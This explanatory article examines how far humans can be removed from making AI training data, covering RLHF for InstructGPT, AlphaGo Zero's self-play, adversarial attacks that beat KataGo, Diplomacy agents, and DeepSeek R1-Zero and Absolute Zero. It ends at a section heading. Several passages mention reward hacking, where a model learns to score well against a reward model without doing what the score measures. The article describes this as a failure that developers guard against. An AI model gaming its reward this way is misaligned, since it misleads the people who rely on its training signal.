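# Can humans be removed from the production of AI training data?

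## What would it mean to take humans out of the making of training data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from training data, which includes text to imitate, tasks to attempt, and some measure of how good each attempt was. That measure is a training signal, meaning anything used to determine which outputs a model should become more likely to produce. People once supplied nearly all of this material. Models now write and grade a growing share of it, so developers work with successive models, each helping to produce the data or scores that train the next. How far people could withdraw from this process is an open question that matters for how fast AI can improve and who directs it.

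In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether there was any hope of removing humans from the loop and having a model improve itself, as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo had. Sutskever, who had co-authored the AlphaGo paper, said "Yeah, definitely," but the world he went on to describe still had human teachers, who would do 1% of the work while the AI did 99%. He added that "you don't want it to be 100% AI."

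The two halves of Sutskever's answer don't quite match, because "definitely" is about what is possible and "you don't want" is about what is desirable. He gave no reason for keeping the last 1%, and he didn't say what it was 1% of.

A moment earlier, Patel had asked when most of the data for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) would come from AI. Sutskever replied that it already did. He said that people's judgements trained a reward function, and the model and the reward function then produced the rest of the data automatically. By his account, OpenAI was already part of the way to 99% when he gave that figure.

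In November 2025, after Sutskever had left to found his own company, Patel asked him in *Ilya Sutskever* about self-play, a training method in which a system produces its own experience by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. Sutskever said it had interested him because it makes models using computing power alone, which is very attractive to anyone who thinks data will run out. But he now found the old form, in which agents compete against each other, too narrow to be good for much beyond negotiation, conflict and strategising. He thought self-play had survived in altered form, in set-ups where one model debates another or earns a reward for finding mistakes in another's work.

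### How a model learns to answer a medical question

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A good reply is that she shouldn't without asking her doctor, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and that paracetamol is usually safer. Training a model to give that reply takes several stages.

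Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. That text includes drug leaflets, pharmacology lectures and forum posts by people on warfarin. Sutskever described such data to Patel as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the amount at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a leading model, against about 200 million for a person growing up. A model fresh from pretraining has processed the facts about warfarin, but it may well follow the woman's question with three more questions, as a forum page would, because it has learned to predict text rather than to help the person asking.

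In the next stage, imitation, people write good replies to sample requests and the model learns to reproduce them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this stage and the one after it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the classic account of both. They hired about 40 contractors, collected example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on them as a step towards InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

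Then comes reinforcement learning from a reward model. The model writes several replies to the warfarin question, and a person ranks them. Such judgements are human feedback. (If a model does the ranking, the term is AI feedback.) A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number *r*, so that the gap between two numbers matches the odds that a person would prefer one reply to the other:

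P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either; if A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the rankings people gave are likely under these predictions. The main model then writes many replies, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. No person needs to read these replies. But the reward model only estimates people's preferences, and a model trained hard against it can learn to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this with a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its imitation-stage version.

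The stage that has grown most since then uses a verifiable reward, a score from a program that checks the answer, rather than anyone's opinion. A program can't check answers to the woman's question as it stands, so someone has to recast it, say as an exam question that lists four painkillers, with "C" as the correct answer. The model can then reason at any length, choose a letter, and score 1 or 0. Sutskever described to Patel a model that takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution, and the solution's grade is then used as the training signal for every step. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel treats the procedure as a way to manufacture data. Developers use computing power to generate attempts until a verifier (anything that decides whether an output is right) accepts some, then train the model on those. This works only if the model already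 has some chance of reaching the right answer, which Patel thinks is why developers still buy worked examples from experts in every field they care about.

The exam item no longer tests whether the model would have sent the woman to her doctor, because the program that grades it only looks for "C".

### Where people stand in the process

People can contribute at seven places. The right-hand column follows Ouyang and colleagues.

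| Role | For the warfarin question | For InstructGPT in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the raw text | Pharmacists, patients and journalists who wrote about warfarin | Authors of the internet text behind GPT-3 |
| Setting tasks | The woman who asks | Customers, who wrote all 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning; contractors, who wrote most of the prompts for imitation |
| Showing answers | A nurse who writes a sample reply | The contractors |
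| Judging outputs | A nurse who ranks four replies | The contractors, and then the reward model |
| Building the verifier | An examiner who writes the answer key | Researchers, who trained the reward model on the rankings |
| Auditing the result | A doctor who tries new questions on the finished model | The contractors, plus a second group who had produced no training data |
| Choosing the goal | Whoever decides that caution matters more than a quick reply | Researchers, through their instructions to the contractors |

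Judges and auditors both rate outputs, but only a judge's ratings go back into training, where the model adapts to them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. A good result shows that the model has fitted those raters, including their quirks, but not that the raters captured what the researchers wanted. This is why Ouyang and colleagues brought in the second group, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group had. They also trained reward models on four fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6% on the held-out labellers, and the labellers themselves agreed with one another about 73% of the time. So the model had learned more than the tastes of particular contractors. But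 similar contractors, however many were asked, could not show whether a haematologist would have approved of its replies.

### One per cent of what?

Suppose people make 10,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained on them scores 10 million outputs. People have made 0.1% of the judgements, but they are the source of all of them. The model extrapolates every score from their comparisons, so people with different preferences would have changed all the scores.

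The method began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes experiments where people watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. That was enough to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, from 900 comparisons in under an hour, though nobody had written a formula that defines a backflip. For an Atari game, the paper estimates about five hours of human labour, costing $36 at the US minimum wage, and $25 for a day of computing. Human labour therefore made up 59% of the combined cost, even though people judged so few of the interactions.

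The timing of that small share also mattered. Christiano and colleagues ran a version in which a program, replacing the human judges, made all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. As the agent changed, it reached situations that the early comparisons hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue throughout training.

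By count, people made between a third and just over half of the judgements used to train InstructGPT, far more than 1%. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, or between 133,000 and 299,000 answers in all, and the reward model scored 256,000 during reinforcement learning. People's example answers came to only about 0.6 million tokens, going by the average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report. *War and Peace* is longer.

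The reinforcement-learning stage made the model worse at some standard language tests, so the researchers mixed in passages from GPT-3's original training text, eight for every answer the model wrote. That added roughly two million passages, mostly written by humans, to the model's 256,000 answers. Sutskever's remark that AI creates all the data in this process is true of the answers but not of the added passages.

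With verifiable rewards, the model produces a much larger share of the items. Patel says in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models make hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. If a person writes one task and the model attempts it a thousand times, the human share of the resulting items is about 0.1%. The model's own output may now also account for most of the computing power used in training. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he was repeating what people say on Twitter.

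Estimates based on spending put the human share much higher. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenues of the large data-labelling companies and got about 3.1 times the cost of computing for that year's leading models. The ratio probably overstates the human share, because it compares the labelling firms' entire revenue with the cost of only the final training runs of a handful of models, leaving out earlier experiments. Even if the ratio is several times too high, people account for far more than 1% of the spending.

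Measuring by labour gives the most lopsided result. In the position paper *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), Kandpal and Raffel estimate that paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training runs. At 100 times, people account for 99% of the total and machines for 1%, the reverse of Sutskever's proportions. One objection is that nobody has to write the text again and the same text serves many models, so the estimate measures past work and is little guide to the work that remains. But anyone who claims that AI does 99% of the work has to decide whether to count that past work, and most don't say whether they do.

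### Three meanings of removal

"Removing the human" is ambiguous in a similar way. In the strictest sense, it means using no human-made data at all. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, did this in Go by learning without any human games. It is hard to see how a chatbot could do the same, since the woman's question is in a human language and concerns a drug that people made and tested. Pretraining on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, doesn't help if that model learned from people.

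In a weaker sense, taking humans out means using no new human labels. The developer keeps its existing text, but after some date people produce no more sample replies, rankings or answer keys. A developer could try this now, and experiments can show whether it works. It's easy to overstate how much human work this removes. Ouyang and colleagues correctly describe their reinforcement-learning dataset as having no human labels, but customers had written every prompt in it, and the reward model had been trained on contractors' rankings.

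In the remaining sense, removing humans means that no person chooses the goal, picks the tasks, decides what the verifier rewards, or looks at the result and stops the process. This does not always coincide with the other two senses. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but people had fixed the rules and made winning the goal. An automated system that gathered web pages and set its own targets would use human data without any person making these decisions.

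A count of data also leaves out human decisions. Ouyang and colleagues told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations. The training instructions, chosen by a few researchers, affected every ranking and, through the reward model, all 256,000 scores. The shift to machine-made data has not reduced the need for such choices. Sutskever told Patel that in pretraining nobody had to think hard about which data to use, because the answer was everything. Reinforcement learning requires a developer to choose tasks, and he has heard that every company now has teams that do only this. He suspects that they often take inspiration from the public tests on which the company hopes to look good.

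## How did Go programs learn without human games, and where did that method fall short?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. AlphaGo, the program in Patel's question to Sutskever, dealt with this by first learning from human play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network that learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It picked the expert's move 57% of the time.

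A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, trained to win rather than to imitate, and came to beat the original network in more than 80% of games. It then played 30 million games against itself, and the researchers used one position from each to train a second network to predict the winner. Human games had worked less well for this because all the positions in a game share one result, and the network memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on but 0.37 on new ones. Training on the self-play positions reduced the error on new positions to 0.234. AlphaGo therefore already relied on machine-made data for a task where human games were inadequate.

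The human moves were still useful. AlphaGo played better when the network trained to imitate them guided its search than when the stronger network, trained further by reinforcement learning, did. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. The program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

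*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any expert games. Its network started with random weights, so its first games were random.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

The network takes a board position and produces a prior probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, which is a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). Before each move, the program uses the network to run a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation works its way down a tree of continuations, and at every position it takes the move *a* with the highest score:

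score(a) = Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value the search has found after move *a*, P(a) is the network's prior for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that position, and k is a constant. The first part of the score is higher for moves that have turned out well, and the second is higher for moves with a high prior that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network estimates its value, and the search averages that estimate into Q for every move that led there.

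Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but looking further ahead would show that A is poor, B slightly good and C strong. To keep the arithmetic short, let k be 1, run 20 simulations rather than 1,600, have each move return the same value every time, and count an untried move's value as 0. The search starts with A, which has the highest prior, and then tries B in five of the next six simulations. The bonus for C grows while it remains untried, and the search first tries it on the eighth simulation. C returns +0.5, and the search chooses it in 12 of the last 13 simulations.

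| Move | Network's prior | Value found by search | Simulations | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.3 | 3 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.5 | 12 | 0.60 |

The last column, written π, is each move's share of the simulations, and it becomes the answer that the network should have given. The program picks its actual move from these shares, at random in proportion to them for the first 30 moves of a game and by taking the largest after that. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Every stored position then gets a second label, *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

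l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

If the network had forecast 0.2 in the example and the player won, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the priors are from the search's shares. It is 1.76 with the old priors and would fall to 0.94 if the network reproduced the last column exactly. The third term discourages large weights, so that the network doesn't simply memorise its games. The retrained network then guides the search in the next batch of 25,000 games, provided it has won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best version. (Paul Christiano, lead author of the backflip experiments, has taken this alternation between a fast learner and a slower, stronger version of itself as a pattern for training AI on tasks too hard for people to judge.)

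Search can correct the network even though most of the values it averages come from that network, because the rules of Go independently determine the position after each move and the winner. A network with random weights can learn something from finished games about positions near the end, where the result is almost settled. Search can then use those better estimates to judge slightly earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening.

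### What the programs achieved

| Program | Training | Match result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days, 4.9 million games | Beat the AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Passed the program Stockfish after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Passed the program Elmo in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
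| AlphaZero, Go | Passed the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after 8 hours | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

The programs in the 100–0 match differed in much more than their use of human games. For a fairer test, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate experts. It remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began from human games. It lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, which suggests that the human start brought no lasting advantage, though the result isn't conclusive because Master also used input features that people had designed by hand.

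AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to play previously unknown variants more often. But it learned ladders, simple capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. Its four hours of chess training understate the computation involved, because AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialised chips. That amounts to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The algorithm was general, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained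 on shogi can't play Go well.

### The conditions that made this possible

Go suits the method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out what follows from any move and who won without human judgment. Simulation is fast enough for millions of games in a few days. The program plays against itself, so its opponent is always equally strong and the results stay informative. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better than others.

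Search also has to reliably improve on the network's own choices, because training teaches the network to copy the search's choices, including its mistakes. In Go the improvement is very large. Search raised the final AlphaGo Zero network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

People still built a good deal into the program. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring method, an input shaped like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position leaves it equivalent. They also borrowed the network's design from image recognition and tuned the search using a preliminary run.

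People also chose how to score the games. Human players normally stop when the result is clear and agree on which stranded stones are dead, but a program can't easily do this in the random games it plays at the start. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which mechanically score any final position.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which planned using a learned model of what each move would lead to instead of the game's rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is the level of a human tester. But the real game still ran on exact rules and returned the true new position and any reward after every move. MuZero could plan without the rules only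 because it had trained on millions of correct examples of their effects.

The quality of the learned model mattered too. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for much longer than it had in training. In Atari, the gains were smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. The researchers suggest this may be because the model was less accurate in Atari. They did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

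### Where a superhuman Go program loses to a bad one

KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversarial networks to beat it. These networks started from random weights and always played against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but they could only make legal moves in the game.

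The researchers' first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under Tromp-Taylor rules its few stranded stones denied KataGo most of its territory. Passing was a real mistake because KataGo had trained under these rules and was set to use them, although human players would have called the stones dead and given KataGo the win.

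The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and trained another adversary. This one found a weakness that did not depend on the scoring. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At 10 million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

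The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional, but an ordinary club player can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developer responded by adding human knowledge to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found more variants, which is still less than Sutskever's 1%. The change worked very well against the original adversary. After more training, however, the adversary was winning again, in 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations, with a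 slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. A new adversary won 91% of games against the strongest KataGo network of late 2023 at 512 simulations, using a different tactic that induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. A version from May 2024 had also trained on positions from that attack, but another ring attack won 56% of games against it at 65,536 simulations.

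Tseng and colleagues' second defence made KataGo harder to attack but did not stop attacks from succeeding. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against, but the last adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 simulations. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the final KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

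The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached top human level but lost 78% of its games against a ring attack.

That makes the type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely one, though they don't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. An equal opponent keeps the games informative, but a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would enter. If both copies misjudge rings in the same way, neither will exploit the error, so it never shows up in the results.

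More recent work in smaller games gives this some support. *GARIP* (2026) describes a variant of self-play that ties the learner to a running average of its past strategies, which keeps it from cycling between strategies as a rock-paper-scissors player might. This made the agents much harder to exploit in games where plain self-play cycles. In a game where it doesn't, plain self-play produced the agents that were hardest to exploit, which suggests that the variant helps by preventing cycling rather than by improving training in general. It is unknown whether it would protect a Go program. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play agents in small poker games are brittle and don't recover with further training, but the attacker in those games can delete the victim's options, which no Go player can do.

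Machines found the ring attack without any human games, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 without exploiting the flaw. KataGo's training had therefore lacked a different opponent, which another network could provide. People still had to suspect that a superhuman program might have such a flaw, decide to look for it, and recognise that losing to such a weak player was a fault worth fixing. KataGo's ratings against other strong programs would not have revealed the problem.

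### When the other player is a partner

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is in principle a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent. A program that found it would not need to know anything about people, though KataGo evidently hasn't found it. Cooperative games have no equivalent strategy, because whether a move is good depends on what one's partner expects.

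Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen, put onions in a pot, and score together for each soup they serve. The researchers trained some agents by self-play. They also recorded pairs of people playing, trained a network to imitate them, and trained another agent with this imitation as its partner. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with an imitation of a human, they did significantly worse than the agent trained with one. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

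Two cooks circling a counter never collide if both always walk clockwise or both always walk anticlockwise. Self-play can settle on either convention, but only evidence of how people play can show which one they use.

Diplomacy adds rivalry to cooperation. Seven players each command a European power and give orders simultaneously, and they seldom get far without one another's support. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used no human data to train an agent called DORA on the version that forbids messages. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In the full game, it learned a style of play incompatible with that of agents trained from human games. The researchers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several stable ways to play, and that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play among people.

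A year later, Bakhtin and colleagues repaired this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They first trained a network to imitate human players. They then had a new agent, Diplodocus, learn by self-play to maximise

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where π stands for the agent's move probabilities, τ for those of the human imitator, and KL for a standard measure of how far the first lie from the second. With λ at zero this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large λ it is imitation. In between, the agent looks for better moves but pays a price for ones that people would find strange. Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every human who played more than two games, and they finished first and third by Elo rating.

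This is the same kind of penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, but in Diplomacy it served a different purpose. From the human games, the agent learned which of several workable conventions the other players would follow. It could not have worked this out from the rules, even with unlimited computing power. Much of what people want from a chatbot is also a matter of convention, such as what a polite refusal sounds like or how much detail a short answer should have.

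### Can the method leave games behind?

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and its successors, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the next agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, meaning the consequences of their own actions. They reason that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know and that useful human data is running low, while experience keeps growing and gets more advanced as the agent does.

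One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, so people wrote about 0.1% of the total. But formal mathematics, like Go, has exact rules and indisputable results. Much of programming does too, and the 2025 system Absolute Zero has a language model write its own programming tasks. It is less clear what happens without those conditions, and Silver and Sutton accept that real problems lack the single, precisely defined reward of a game.

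Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). By April 2026 it had raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation, with no established commercial product and with AlphaZero as its main model (Exame, *Quem é David Silver*, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). In September it named six cofounders, several from DeepMind (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). These developments are better evidence of Silver's reputation than of whether the method will transfer.

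Using the method outside Go requires replacing nearly every condition that Go provides. Silver and Sutton propose that agents act in the real world and learn a model of it, which would replace exact rules in planning. MuZero planned with a learned model in much the same way. Planning is then only as reliable as the model, and MuZero's Atari results suggest that it may help much less when the model is inaccurate.

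One proposal for tasks that have no winner is to base rewards on measurable effects. An agent that helps someone get fitter might learn from heart rate, sleep and the number of steps walked, while one that teaches Spanish might learn from exam results. A network would choose and combine such measurements to suit the user's stated goal, and the user's feedback would correct it when it chose badly. This is probably where the analogy with Go is weakest. Winning is the Go program's actual goal, but a step count only tends to go with fitness, and shaking the step counter also raises it. The proposal depends on people noticing such differences and reporting them. People would therefore still choose the goal and judge the outcome, though perhaps for a very small share of the data.

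There is no real substitute for fast simulation. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience, which would suit an agent that acts as a fitness coach. But AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to play well, and nobody can run that many trials of a blood thinner. Sutton doesn't expect simulators to solve this problem. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he believes the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. He and the co-founder of his company, Oak Lab, also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

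Outside games, the learner also lacks an equal opponent. A Go program plays copies of itself that improve as it does, so the next game is always about the right difficulty. Medical cases don't get harder as the learner improves. For tasks like these, someone or something has to keep finding ones that the learner can only just manage.

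## How far can language models train themselves when a program can check the answer?

Some questions have answers as definite as the result of a Go game, so a program can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used such verifiable rewards to train a language model, R1-Zero, without giving it any worked solutions to imitate after pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes that model and its better-known successor, R1, whose training involved people again.

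### Learning from right and wrong answers

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pretraining. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored each one:

reward = accuracy + format

In mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched a reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers, but nothing assessed the reasoning itself. DeepSeek didn't use reward models at this stage because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

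The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so training doesn't favor any answer over another.

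Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model produced about 5.3 million answers in total. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the most common of several answers counted. Both final scores are far above the average for human entrants. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it went back over earlier steps and tried alternatives, although nobody had shown it how at this stage.

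The base model had probably seen such reasoning before. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data included a great deal of worked mathematics and code, and that some of its web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models. People also supplied questions with known answers. For reinforcement learning on reasoning, DeepSeek assembled about 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Some of the logic problems were machine-made. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

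### Why DeepSeek added human-curated data

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and at general questions, which its training had not covered.

For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples in a more readable style. To make these, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct solutions as natural, conversational reasoning. A language model then rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for product design reasons, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. After a round of reinforcement learning, it trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems with machine-written solutions. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based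 rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after the rewritten examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

Training on the rewritten examples produced a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was much worse at maths. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in maths to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then restored the model's maths performance. The finished R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and somewhat worse on graduate-level science, so the human-curated data mostly improved how the model responded to users.

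Even here, models did much of the judging. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies that another of its models had compared. The company used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because training against them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

### Letting the model write the questions

R1-Zero still needed a stock of questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to do without one by giving a single model two roles. As proposer it writes programming tasks, and as solver it answers them. Each round goes as follows:

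1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different program, with an input for it. It might write a program that adds the two largest numbers in a list, with the input 3, 9, 4.
2. Python runs the program. If the program crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives different outputs on two runs, the system discards the task. Otherwise the output, here 13, becomes the true answer.
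3. The solver gets the task with one part missing. It may have to work out the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs.
4. Python checks the answer. If the missing part was the input, anything that produces 13 counts, so 6 and 7 would do. If it was the program, Python also tries it on examples that the solver hasn't seen.
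5. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer, the proposer earns one for a useful task, and training updates the model on both.

The researchers started the process with one program that returns its input, and they note that the model could have started without it.

The system judges whether a task is useful by having the solver attempt it several times. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds.

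| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |

The zeros are there for the same reason as in R1-Zero's training, where a question that the model always or never gets right is no use. The formula favours tasks that are almost impossible, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts per task, the proposer gets a reward of 0.875 if one attempt succeeds and zero if none do. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a reward that peaks at a success rate of one half, as it does in R-Zero, a similar system, and the results were slightly worse.

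The proposer's exact reward may not matter much. When Zhao and colleagues only prompted the proposer instead of training it, the average score fell by 1.4 points. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks that its new ones should differ from. Variety in the tasks seems to have mattered more than precise control of their difficulty.

### What Absolute Zero achieved

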